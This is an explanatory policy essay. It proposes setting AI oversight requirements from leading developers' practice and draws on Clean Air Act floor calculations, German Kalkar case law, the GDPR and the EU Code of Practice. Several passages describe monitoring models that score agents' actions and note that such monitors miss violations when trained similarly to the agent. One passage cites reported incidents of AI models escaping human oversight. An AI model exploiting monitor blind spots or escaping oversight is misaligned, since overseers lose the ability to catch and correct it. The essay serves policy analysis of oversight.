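# Defining a Best-Available Benchmark for AI Oversight from the Practices of Leading Developers

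## What a best-available benchmark is and why a law might want one

A best-available benchmark is a level of performance or practice that a law requires of a whole industry and sets according to what the best existing performers do. (AI researchers also use "benchmark" in a different sense, for the test sets on which they score models.) The idea comes from the U.S. Clean Air Act, under which the regulator computes the least strict limit it may set for a hazardous air pollutant, called the floor, from what the best-performing existing plants have achieved. A legislature could similarly require each company that builds advanced AI to oversee its systems as well as the best of these companies already do.

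A best-available benchmark is attractive because lawmakers who tried to specify a level of AI oversight themselves would have to choose among methods that are still immature and that developers revise within months. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate for binding federal safety standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups cited incidents over the summer, including cases of AI models escaping human oversight. They said the government should set the standards but did not say what level of oversight to require, so a senator drafting the standards would face that choice.

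### Oversight and frontier developers

Oversight means the methods a developer uses to check what an AI system does and correct it, including methods where other AI models help people check. The simplest is plain review, in which staff or contractors read a sample of a model's answers and mark the false or harmful ones. The developer then uses the marks to train the model further. This works as long as the reviewer can tell good work from bad, which is doubtful when the output is ten thousand lines of code or a proof outside the reviewer's field.

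Developers also use models to help people review work. For example, one model writes a program, a second model lists the faults it finds, and a person checks the list instead of the whole program. The person can review far more work but mostly sees only the faults the second model found, and two models with similar training may well miss the same faults.

Agents need a different kind of oversight. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a company's computers, and it may cause harm before anyone reviews the finished work. A developer can have a monitoring model read each action, score how suspicious it looks, and hold the most suspicious actions until a person has reviewed them. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day and its staff can examine a thousand. Then 99.9 percent of the actions go through on the monitor's score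 alone. If ten of the million are serious violations, the quality of the oversight depends on how many of those ten are among the thousand that staff examine. Two developers could both truthfully report that they monitor their agents, even if one catches nine of the ten violations and the other catches two.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the group, and lists of frontier developers usually include xAI, Meta and Microsoft as well. The group has no sharp boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators mostly prefer thresholds based on computing power and money. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for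 laboratory staff, explain that California's law, SB 53, applies to developers who have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The law imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Sources disagree on how many companies meet the stricter test. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* puts the number at about five to eight. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts only xAI and OpenAI, because estimates as of May 2026 placed just three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Those estimates also contradict Brookings' statement that no existing model reaches it. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as subject to California and EU rules too. The longer list is probably more accurate, since outsiders can only estimate training compute and the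 leading models of late 2026 are newer than the three models CSIS cites.

### Four ways to write the requirement

A legislature that wants good oversight can prescribe a method. Illinois did so in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, is more detailed. According to Kodama and Chen, it calls for evaluators to have adequate access to a model before release and recommends at least twenty business days. It is easy to check whether a company has granted the twenty days, but the company may learn little from them, and the right number may be different for next year's models. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) opposes writing detailed technical standards into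 statute because capabilities and best practices change.

The legislature can instead prescribe a result and leave the method to the company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of medical scan analysis, where regulators can measure human and AI performance objectively, require the AI to match the human, and raise the requirement as the AI improves. It adds that most activities have no generally agreed metrics. A result standard for oversight might require a developer to catch 95 percent of the serious violations that an examiner plants among its agents' actions. Even with an agreed test, someone has to choose the percentage. A 95 percent requirement would change nothing if the worst developer already catches 97 percent, and if the best catches only 80 percent, it would either stop the whole industry or, more likely, go unenforced.

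A law can also set an acceptable level of risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July 2026, would require the largest developers to mitigate enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether a developer meets this standard.

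In its simplest form, the test compares expected benefit with expected harm. A model with expected benefit *B*, and one possible catastrophe of cost *L* and probability *p*, passes if *pL* is less than *B*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B/L*. If *B* is $10 billion and *L* is $1 trillion, the threshold is 1 percent. Whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm is arguably the question that matters most in the end, but nobody can currently reliably tell a catastrophe probability of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent, so the verdict would rest largely on the assessor's judgment.

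The remaining option is to require what the best performers achieve. For AI oversight, a regulator might give every frontier developer the same set of planted violations, find out whose oversight misses the fewest, and require the others to match that miss rate. The statute would then contain a rule for calculating the required rate from the leaders' results.

Ordinary negligence law is already somewhat comparative in this way. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers in September 2026. Under it, the commerce secretary could request proof that a company is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that when people owe an open-ended duty like this, courts judge them against the performance they would expect of other people. But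 that standard requires only reasonable performance, which can be a good deal worse than the best.

### Where AI law stands

No known AI law calculates its minimum standard from measured performance. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026: six US state bills (some of them now law), the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks, and take measures against those risks. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator, which is nearly the opposite of a best-available benchmark. The comparison does not cover the national laws of China or South Korea.

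Several texts mention good practice without requiring anyone to match it. California's law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national, international and industry-consensus standards, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has similar wording about "widely-accepted" best practices. A practice becomes widely accepted when most companies have adopted it, so a new method used by only one leading developer would not qualify, however well it worked. The EU Code comes closer to a best-available benchmark because it refers to "best practice" and "state of the art", but it doesn't define a computed level for either term.

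The closest proposal is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that would put a "rising floor" under every covered developer's safety framework. The regulator would set the floor on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' published commitments and research, government technical analysis, independent safety research and the combined findings of its own examinations. If one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator can require more of every covered developer in the next cycle. ARI leaves the level to the regulator's independent judgment, with no formula, and expressly rejects both averaging industry custom and defaulting to industry best practices.

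Air law is a precedent from another field, but applying its method to AI oversight is still a thought experiment because nobody has yet run such a system for AI.

### The case for copying the best

The main argument for a best-available benchmark is that it settles in advance whether the standard is feasible. A company that calls a 95 percent catch rate impossible has a weak case if a competitor already reaches it. The regulator also only has to find out who is doing best now, rather than predict which technique will work next year and what catch rate it will allow.

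There also seems to be a good deal to gain from bringing the rest up to the best. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A rule that held all seven to the practice of the three would have changed what the other four had to do, without anyone inventing a new method. (The index graded what firms reported, so some of the four may have tested more than they disclosed.)

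Competition is another argument for a legal benchmark. Careful oversight takes staff, computing power and time, and a company that takes it on alone may fall behind. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy reflects this pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy's separate list of measures that the company will keep regardless of what its competitors do, such as its protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A legal benchmark would hold every competitor to the same minimum, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

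A best-available benchmark would also make it harder for developers to retreat from their safety commitments. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball write that each of the three leading developers has, over two years, walked back or worked around its own commitments, with no external standard to prevent it. They add that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A best-available benchmark would fill only part of that gap, because it would require every developer to do at least as well as the leaders, who may themselves be doing too little. ARI addresses this by letting proven feasibility inform the minimum standard without limiting how strict it can be.

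The feasibility argument also has a weakness. Another developer may not be able to copy, at a bearable cost, what one developer achieves on its own systems with its own tools and several hundred specialists. A power plant can usually buy the filter its neighbour uses, but it is much less clear that a company can buy a monitoring model built for another developer's agents and have it work on its own.

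### Four questions for the design

Whoever drafts such a law has to decide which developers to compare. The pool is tiny by the standards of most regulated industries. If California's threshold covers two companies, the "best performers" may be a single firm, whose results in one good year would set the legal standard for everyone. A lower threshold would widen the pool. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and CSIS reports about fifteen models between that and 10²⁶. But some of those models may be easier to oversee than the leaders' models, so a good score on them would be less informative.

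A ranking also needs one test that every developer takes, and current proposals do not provide for one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, each verification organisation would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applies for a licence. This would leave room for experiment in a young field, but developers with different verifiers might receive results that nobody can compare.

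The drafters must also decide how the benchmark changes over time. Leading developers' oversight improves, but it sometimes gets worse, for instance when a new model is harder to monitor than the last. The House bill has the government review its minimum requirements at least once a year but does not tie the revision to what any developer has achieved. ARI would never let the public's margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's, though it would allow particular technical standards to relax as safety science advances. A yearly cycle may well be too slow for methods that change within months.

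The hardest question may be whether leading developers will reveal what they can do. According to the coalition letter that ARI published, neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow best practices. The transparency reports in the FRONTIER Act would only partly fix this. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that developers may redact them to protect trade secrets and risk-prevention mechanisms, and an unusually good oversight method could qualify on both grounds. A regulator could in principle learn of the method through the verification organisations, which would see unredacted material. But a verifier can only examine what a developer has built, tested and written down. Under a best-available benchmark, a developer that shows a better result raises the legal minimum for its rivals and for its own future models, so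 it may prefer not to find out how well it could do.

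## How the Clean Air Act sets a floor from the best performers

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act is probably the most developed best-available benchmark in law. It covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, lead and dioxins, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has set limits under it for power plants, brick kilns, industrial boilers and hazardous waste incinerators. Companies and environmental groups have challenged many of these limits in court, and the rulings show in detail what can go wrong when a regulator tries to work out what the best performers achieve.

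### Why Congress gave up on setting limits by risk

From 1970 the Act required EPA to set these limits by risk. EPA had to list the hazardous pollutants, find the level at which each one harmed health, and set a limit that left an ample margin of safety. In twenty years it listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016), a ruling better known as *U.S. Sugar*, the judges put this down to unrealistic deadlines and scientific uncertainty about which substances were dangerous. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court that reviews EPA's national rules.)

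In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to derive the limits from what existing plants had already achieved. EPA could measure that without first settling how dangerous each pollutant was. Congress left risk to a second stage, in which EPA deals with any significant danger that remains once these technology-based limits are in place. Congress also gave EPA a reason to meet its deadlines. NACAA (2012), the association of state and local air pollution agencies, explains that if EPA misses the deadline for an industry, state and local authorities have 18 months to write limits for that industry's plants case by case.

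The drawback of the 1990 approach is that a limit computed from the best plants' performance could be stricter than health requires or far too lenient.

### Who is compared with whom

EPA first sorts sources (the plants or units it regulates) into categories, such as brick kilns or coal-fired power plants. The strict rules apply to major sources, which could emit at least 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined. EPA may set looser limits for smaller sources, based on generally available technology.

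EPA may also divide a category by class, type or size and compute a separate floor for each subcategory. A dirty type of plant with its own subcategory therefore only has to match the best of its own type. NACAA counted 38 subcategories in EPA's 2011 proposal for boilers. NACAA accepted dividing boilers by fuel (coal, biomass, liquid and gas) but thought the finer divisions by boiler design were unjustified.

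Within each subcategory, EPA separates new sources from existing ones. New sources must comply as soon as a standard takes effect, since their owners can design for it, while existing sources have up to three years. In *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that a source is new only if construction began after EPA first proposed the particular standard. The company had finished a $65 million boiler in 2019 that met the strictest limits then in force, but EPA treated it as new under limits proposed in 2020. Complying with those limits would have required tens of millions of dollars in retrofits.

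### Computing the floor

The term "floor" is confusing, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), because the minimum strictness it sets is a maximum level of emissions.

For existing sources in a category of 30 or more, the floor is "the average emission limitation achieved by the best performing 12 percent". In smaller categories, it is the average achieved by the best five sources. For new sources, the floor is the level of control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source". EPA does not consider cost when it sets the floor.

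Suppose there are 100 brick kilns, and the cleanest twelve emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 grams of mercury for the same quantity of bricks. The average of the twelve is 6.5 grams, so EPA cannot let any existing kiln emit more than that (leaving aside an allowance for variability, explained below). Even among these twelve, six would have to cut their emissions. A new kiln would have to match the cleanest one, at 1 gram.

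EPA repeats the calculation for each pollutant. The best performers on mercury may be different plants from the best performers on lead, and every plant has to meet both limits.

The best-five rule makes the floor weaker in small categories. Five sources are the top fifth of a category of 25 but the top half of a category of ten, and with five or fewer sources the floor is the industry average. *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets* (Parker and Shrager, 2014), an EPA memorandum, covers a subcategory of two furnaces, where EPA had to count both as best performers. An industry of six companies would get a floor close to its average.

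### What "for which the Administrator has emissions information" means

EPA takes the best 12 percent of only those existing sources "for which the Administrator [the head of EPA] has emissions information", so it does not have to test every plant in the country.

*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology* (Cole, 2011), a contractor's memorandum to EPA, gives the numbers for one rule on power plants. The main coal subcategory had 1,082 units, but EPA had mercury data for only 388 of them. It based the mercury floor on 12 percent of the 388, or 47 units. For the other pollutants, it used 12 percent of all 1,082, or 130 units. A second coal subcategory had 36 units, with mercury data for 11, so its mercury floor was based on two units. With seven fewer units in that subcategory, the best-five rule would have applied instead.

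The qualification can loosen or tighten the floor, depending on which plants have been tested. If the 388 units are a fair sample, the best 12 percent of them will give about the same floor as the whole industry would. The floor will be stricter if the tested units are cleaner than the rest, and laxer if they are dirtier. The best-five rule instead covers sources for which EPA "has or could reasonably obtain" information, which seems to put more of a duty on EPA to collect it.

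The courts have mostly let EPA use the data it has, even when the data are poor. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit allowed EPA to use data from tests in which plants had deliberately added metals and chlorine to the waste and adjusted their pollution controls to work less well. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had argued that normal emissions tend to be less than half as high. In the 2024 boiler case, the same court let EPA calculate standards proposed in 2020 from a 2013 dataset, although newer data would have made some of them stricter.

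EPA had less discretion in a rule for sewage sludge incinerators. Section 129 of the Act, which covers them, has nearly the same floors but refers to the best 12 percent of units in the category, without the words about available information. EPA chose which incinerators to survey by their control equipment, assuming that the best equipment would produce the lowest emissions. State databases then showed that some other incinerators had lower emissions than the ones EPA had picked. Sentelle (2013), in *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, sent this part of the rule back for a better explanation.

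In the same case, the court agreed that EPA could disregard a claim by the city of Palo Alto because the city had not sent the supporting documents EPA had asked for. Palo Alto had told EPA that it cut its incinerator's mercury emissions far below the floor by reducing the mercury that went in.

### Going beyond the floor

After setting the floor, EPA decides whether a stricter standard is achievable. It must consider cost, energy use, and health and environmental effects other than those on air quality. The statute does not specify how to weigh these factors, and judges rarely overrule EPA's choice.

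EPA often decides against setting standards stricter than the floor. In the rule that led to *Cement Kiln*, it set 49 floors and only five beyond-the-floor standards. For sewage sludge incinerators, it proposed a stricter mercury limit, then dropped it when the cost came to $80,000 to $100,000 per pound of mercury removed.

One of the EPA decisions that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2016 concerned six waste-burning units. Four needed new filters and other controls just to meet the floor. EPA declined to require the same equipment on the other two, where it would have cost $1.1 million a year, or about $230,000 per ton of pollution removed. Nearly all of the strictness in rules like these comes from the floor, which helps explain why both sides fight so hard over how EPA computes it.

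### Results count, not equipment

The Act uses "achievable" for the overall standard, which takes cost into account, and "achieved" for the floor. EPA's early method did not keep the two separate. For hazardous waste incinerators and kilns, the agency found the best 12 percent of sources and identified the main control technology used by the better half of them. It then considered every source that used this technology properly and set the floor at the worst result in that larger group.

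EPA chose this method because it thought a company that installed the right equipment and ran it well should be able to count on complying. In *Cement Kiln* the D.C. Circuit rejected the method because the floor has to reflect what the best sources actually achieve, even if other sources with the same technology can't match it.

The evidence was against EPA too. Among sources with the same type of control, dioxin emissions ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic metre, a more than 7,000-fold difference. The Sierra Club pointed out that the best plants might have newer versions of the equipment, better-trained operators or a better overall design. EPA said it could not reliably quantify such factors. The court replied that the statute did not require EPA to use technology as a stand-in for results. EPA could keep the method only if it showed with substantial evidence that the other factors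 hardly matter.

In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to low emissions that did not come from control equipment. Brick kilns are located near the mines that supply their clay, because hauling clay long distances is impractical, and some clay contains fewer pollutants. EPA argued that a kiln with cleaner clay had not achieved anything and was only lucky in its location. The court held that the Act does not require any intention to reduce emissions, so that kiln's results count toward the floor.

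EPA had also left the best control devices out of its ranking of large existing kilns, after companies said they could not retrofit their kilns with them. Some kilns, for example, had no sewer access for the wastewater from a wet scrubber, which washes pollutants out of the exhaust. EPA based the floor on the second-best devices instead. The court rejected this as another attempt to replace "achieved" with "achievable".

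Judge Williams agreed with the 2007 decision but wrote separately that, paradoxically, the floor may be stricter for some plants than anything EPA would call achievable after considering cost. These include plants with unsuitable clay or very expensive retrofits. He proposed creating more subcategories, so that EPA compares such plants with others in the same position.

EPA does not have to do this, however. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit decided a second brick case, *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The industry complained that EPA had not grouped kilns by raw material, and the court denied its petition.

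The 2018 case also involved a kiln in South Carolina where Kohler, which makes toilets and sinks, had taken a scrubber out of service. Kohler switched the scrubber back on only because EPA had asked for data, and EPA counted the kiln among the best performers when it set the floor. Kohler challenged the rule and lost.

The D.C. Circuit held that EPA can pick any reasonable measure of "best" but must then use only that measure within the category. EPA had let brick kilns choose among three mercury limits, set per ton of bricks, per hour or by concentration in the exhaust. A small kiln may emit little per hour simply because it makes few bricks, while emitting a lot per ton.

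### Leaving out the best performers

The 2016 *U.S. Sugar* case concerned a simpler way to weaken a floor, which is to leave top performers out of the calculation. EPA had grouped boilers by fuel, and a boiler could join a subcategory if that fuel made up as little as 10 percent of what it burned. But when EPA computed the floors for existing boilers, it counted only those for which the fuel made up at least 90 percent, and for new boilers it counted only those that burned nothing else. Several of the excluded boilers were among the best performers in their subcategories, and some were the very best.

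EPA argued that these boilers were unrepresentative. The argument has some merit, since a boiler that burns a little coal and a lot of gas may be clean for reasons that a coal boiler cannot copy. But the D.C. Circuit held that if EPA puts a source in a subcategory, it has to count that source's results. The judges added that unusually good performance suggests that a stricter standard is appropriate.

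The court did not object to the 10 percent threshold itself. EPA therefore has considerable freedom in defining the group, but it cannot then pick and choose among the members.

The error invalidated 34 of the 202 boiler standards. The court at first struck them down, which would have left the boilers with no limits for those pollutants. EPA asked for a rehearing on the remedy. In December 2016 the D.C. Circuit (2016) agreed to leave the standards, which covered eighteen subcategories, in force while EPA corrected them. The judges said they expected EPA to act promptly, but EPA did not issue the replacements until 2022.

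### Allowing for variability

Emissions from the same plant vary from day to day, while most of EPA's data come from short tests. A typical test has three runs of one to four hours each. If EPA set the limit at the plain average of the best performers' tests, Cole notes, those same plants could exceed it half the time or more. EPA therefore adds a margin, using a formula called the upper prediction limit (UPL):

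UPL = x̄ + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

- x̄ is the mean of the test runs from the best performers.
- s is the standard deviation of those runs, a measure of how widely they are spread.
- n is the number of test runs in the data.
- m is the number of future runs that a plant will average when it tests for compliance, usually three.
- t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table (Student's t-distribution). It depends on n and on the confidence level, which EPA normally sets at 99 percent.

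A plant that performs like the best performers in the data should average below the UPL in 99 of 100 future compliance tests. The 1/n term accounts for the error in estimating the true mean from a few runs. The 1/m term accounts for variation in the compliance test result, which is also an average of only a few runs and would vary even if EPA knew the true mean exactly.

Small samples loosen the limit by making both 1/n and t larger. The value of t is larger because two or three runs give very little idea of how much a plant varies. The table below uses the values of t that Parker and Shrager list, with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and an m of 3 in every row.

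| Test runs (n) | t | √(1/n + 1/m) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.82 | 0.91 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 6.96 | 0.82 | 27.0 |
| 6 | 3.36 | 0.71 | 17.1 |
| 9 | 2.90 | 0.67 | 15.8 |

A plant with three test runs gets a limit 70 percent higher than one with nine, although the measured performance is the same.

Environmental groups argued that the upper prediction limit (UPL) is not an average, since the best performers should almost always stay below it. Their charts showed a floor higher than any level the best performers had recorded. In 2013 Judge Sentelle was also doubtful and sent the formula back to EPA for a proper explanation. EPA then explained that by "average" it meant the long-term average, which a few short tests can only estimate.

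The D.C. Circuit accepted this in 2016. It noted that the charts came from unusually variable data, and that the floor was often only slightly above the highest test result. The court did not rule on the 99 percent confidence level because nobody had challenged it.

NACAA objected that the standard deviation s is calculated from all the best performers' runs together, so it mixes the variation within each plant with the differences between plants. Suppose one plant emits exactly 2 in each of three runs and another emits exactly 10. Neither plant varies, but the six runs together have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the formula gives a limit of about 16, far above anything either plant has emitted.

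### When the best plant gets the laxer limit

The effect of small samples is worst for new sources, because their floor is based on a single plant. If the best plant has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 3 and three test runs, its limit is about 22. The group in the last row of the table has twice the average emissions, but with nine runs its limit is only 15.8.

NACAA found this problem throughout EPA's 2011 boiler proposal. In most subcategories, the floor for new boilers, computed from the best unit, was laxer than the floor for existing boilers, computed from the best 12 percent. That result cannot be right, since the best unit in a group must be at least as clean as the group's average. NACAA also found that almost all existing units already met the proposed limits in many subcategories, so those limits would have added paperwork but reduced pollution very little.

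EPA first responded by tightening the new-source limit to match the existing-source limit in 24 subcategories. NACAA called this a step in the right direction but still wrong, because EPA was still treating the best unit as no better than the average of the leading group.

The sewage sludge rule had the same problem. For sulfur dioxide, the best incinerator's test results ranged from 0.31 to 2.26, while the larger group's ranged from 0.31 to 40.32. Yet the formula gave the best incinerator the higher limit. Sentelle asked how EPA could call the formula accurate for small datasets if the amount of data made so much difference.

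Parker and Shrager's memorandum was EPA's reply. They trace one of the sludge rule's two anomalies to a dataset of only two runs, and the other to using the wrong version of the formula. Two runs are far too few. If a plant's only results were 0.31 and 2.26, the formula would set its limit at about 41. EPA therefore decided not to use the UPL when there are fewer than three runs and to make extra checks when there are three to six. It may, for example, lower the confidence level to 95 or 90 percent, or reconsider which plant is the best.

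Parker and Shrager give an example with two furnaces that make a manganese alloy. The first furnace's emissions were about 22 percent lower on average than the second's but varied far more. The formula gave a limit of 132.8 micrograms per cubic metre from the first furnace and 71.7 from the second. EPA chose the second as the best performer because it was more consistent, which made the limit stricter.

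In 2018 the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's general use of the UPL for small datasets. But it sent back five brick-kiln floors that EPA had adjusted by hand, because EPA had barely explained the adjustments. For two of them, EPA had set aside the best performer's data and used the second-best unit's, without explaining how this complied with a statute that requires it to use the best. It therefore remains somewhat unclear how far EPA can consider consistency when deciding which plant is best.

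The 2016 ruling on the UPL also relied heavily on deference to EPA's reading of the statute. In the 2024 boiler case, the D.C. Circuit explained that, following a Supreme Court decision that year, it no longer defers in this way and instead applies what it considers the best reading. A legislature that copied section 112 today would be safer writing the allowance for variability and the minimum amount of data into the statute.

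## What "state of the art" and "best practice" mean in law

European laws often require companies to follow or consider the "state of the art" without attaching a number to it. A brick kiln owner can look up the mercury limit EPA has computed, but a company under a state-of-the-art clause has to judge for itself what the clause requires, and may learn it was wrong only when a regulator or court examines its case.

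A verbal clause is much easier to apply in a new field, though. Before EPA can compute a floor, it needs a quantity to measure, a group of comparable plants, and test results from at least some of them. AI developers do not yet share a common test of oversight, so a regulator could not compute a floor for them. Under a verbal clause, it could still question experts, read technical papers and compare what companies do. But two well-informed regulators applying the clause could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

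### Three levels in German law

The best-known attempt to rank such phrases by strictness comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeals court doubted that this standard was concrete enough for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

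The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the wording and compared it with two less demanding ones. German lawyers now speak of three levels:

- **Generally accepted rules of technology** (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*). An authority only has to find out what most practitioners in the field think. This is fairly easy to establish, but the law lags behind new techniques until most practitioners accept them.
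- **State of the art** (*Stand der Technik*). A technique can count before it has won general recognition or proved itself in practice. The law keeps up better, but authorities and courts have a harder time establishing the facts because they cannot rely on majority opinion.
- **State of science and technology** (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*). This is the level in the Atomic Energy Act, and it includes current scientific knowledge as well as existing technology. If science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

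The ranking brought some order to a confusing area. German legislation contains about forty different such phrases, according to DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association.

Suppose that most AI developers have staff read a random sample of their agents' actions, while one developer runs a monitoring model that catches far more violations. Researchers have also shown that such monitors miss certain violations when the monitor and the agent were trained similarly, and nobody has solved this problem. Under generally accepted rules, random sampling would be enough. The state of the art would probably require the monitoring model. Under the state of science and technology, a developer might have to keep its agents switched off until someone solves the similar-training problem.

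The Constitutional Court acknowledged that when parliament uses open terms like these, it leaves the difficult work of deciding what they mean to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts. The court accepted this because rigid safety rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and protection. It tolerated some legal uncertainty where the alternative was impractical rules or none.

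The court also accepted that a licensed reactor might still have an accident, since nobody can rule one out with certainty. But the probability must be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it must be. The authorities decide how much of this remaining risk is acceptable.

The appeals court believed that, in a democracy, parliament should decide what dangers people have to live with. The Constitutional Court agreed that parliament must make the fundamental decisions, but held that it had done so by choosing to permit nuclear energy. If new developments call that choice into question, parliament may have a duty to reconsider it.

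This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, with one important difference. At Kalkar, a public authority had to approve the reactor before anyone could build it. Most AI laws have no licensing step, so the developer interprets the open term first and acts on its own interpretation.

### Weighing the state of the art against cost and risk

Many companies know the phrase "state of the art" from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32, in the official text on EUR-Lex, requires anyone who handles personal data to take measures that ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk. In choosing these measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the data handling, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Because the state of the art is only one of these considerations, a company may lawfully use less than the best available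 security.

Article 25, which concerns privacy in the design of systems, also uses the phrase "state of the art", as Article 32 does. The *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, draw on Kalkar and place the state of the art between generally accepted rules and existing scientific knowledge. They describe it as the level of a technology that "exists in the market and is most effective in achieving the objectives identified". A technique that exists only in a research paper would not meet this definition.

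The guidelines add that the state of the art changes over time, so a company that never updates its measures may fall out of compliance. The term also covers organisational measures such as staff training and internal policies. By analogy, the state of the art in AI oversight would include how a developer trains and organises its human reviewers, as well as the software they use.

According to the European Data Protection Board, a company need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective. But it cannot cite cost as a reason to leave people's data without effective protection.

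Suppose a clinic can choose among three security systems. They stop 80, 95 and 97 percent of attacks and cost €20,000, €60,000 and €900,000 a year. The most expensive system is the state of the art in the Board's sense. The clinic could probably justify choosing the middle one, since stopping another two percent of attacks would cost an extra €840,000 a year. The operator of a national database with the health records of 40 million people might not be able to justify that choice, because a breach there would be much worse.

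Under a floor like the one in section 112 of the Clean Air Act, by contrast, if the best-performing clinics averaged 97 percent, every clinic would have to reach that level, whatever the cost. Article 32 has no such floor. It works more like EPA's later decision on whether to go beyond the floor, in which the agency weighs cost and other factors without a fixed formula.

Article 32 also produces few figures that a regulator could use to compute a floor. The Board suggests that companies demonstrate effectiveness with performance indicators, such as false positive and false negative rates, but each company may choose its own indicators and may also explain its reasoning in words. Adherence to an approved code of conduct can also count as evidence of compliance. A regulator can use this evidence to check one company's security, but would struggle to rank many companies with it.

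### The definitions in the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These are, roughly, large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, including the risk that people lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. The Act does not spell out how, so independent experts wrote the voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details.

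The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's official page for the code lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Following that chapter helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act but is not conclusive evidence of it.

The chapter's glossary defines three terms that determine how much a provider has to do:

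- **Best practice** is what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the methods "that best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time".
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes" that go further still.

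Best practice resembles Germany's generally accepted rules, since both depend on acceptance. But in the Code, the acceptance that counts is that of the regulated companies. The chapter's drafters wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. If most of these companies regard an effective but expensive method as unnecessary, it isn't best practice. This can happen without collusion, because companies tend to think well of the methods they already use.

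The Code's definition of state of the art does not depend on what providers accept. It also includes research, so it is broader than the data protection definition, which requires a technology to be on the market. A lawyer who knows the phrase from the GDPR could easily misread the Code. The Code's wording is arguably closer to Germany's "state of science and technology".

Whether a measure is "appropriate" depends on the risk, not on a fixed level, so a modest measure can be appropriate if the risk is small.

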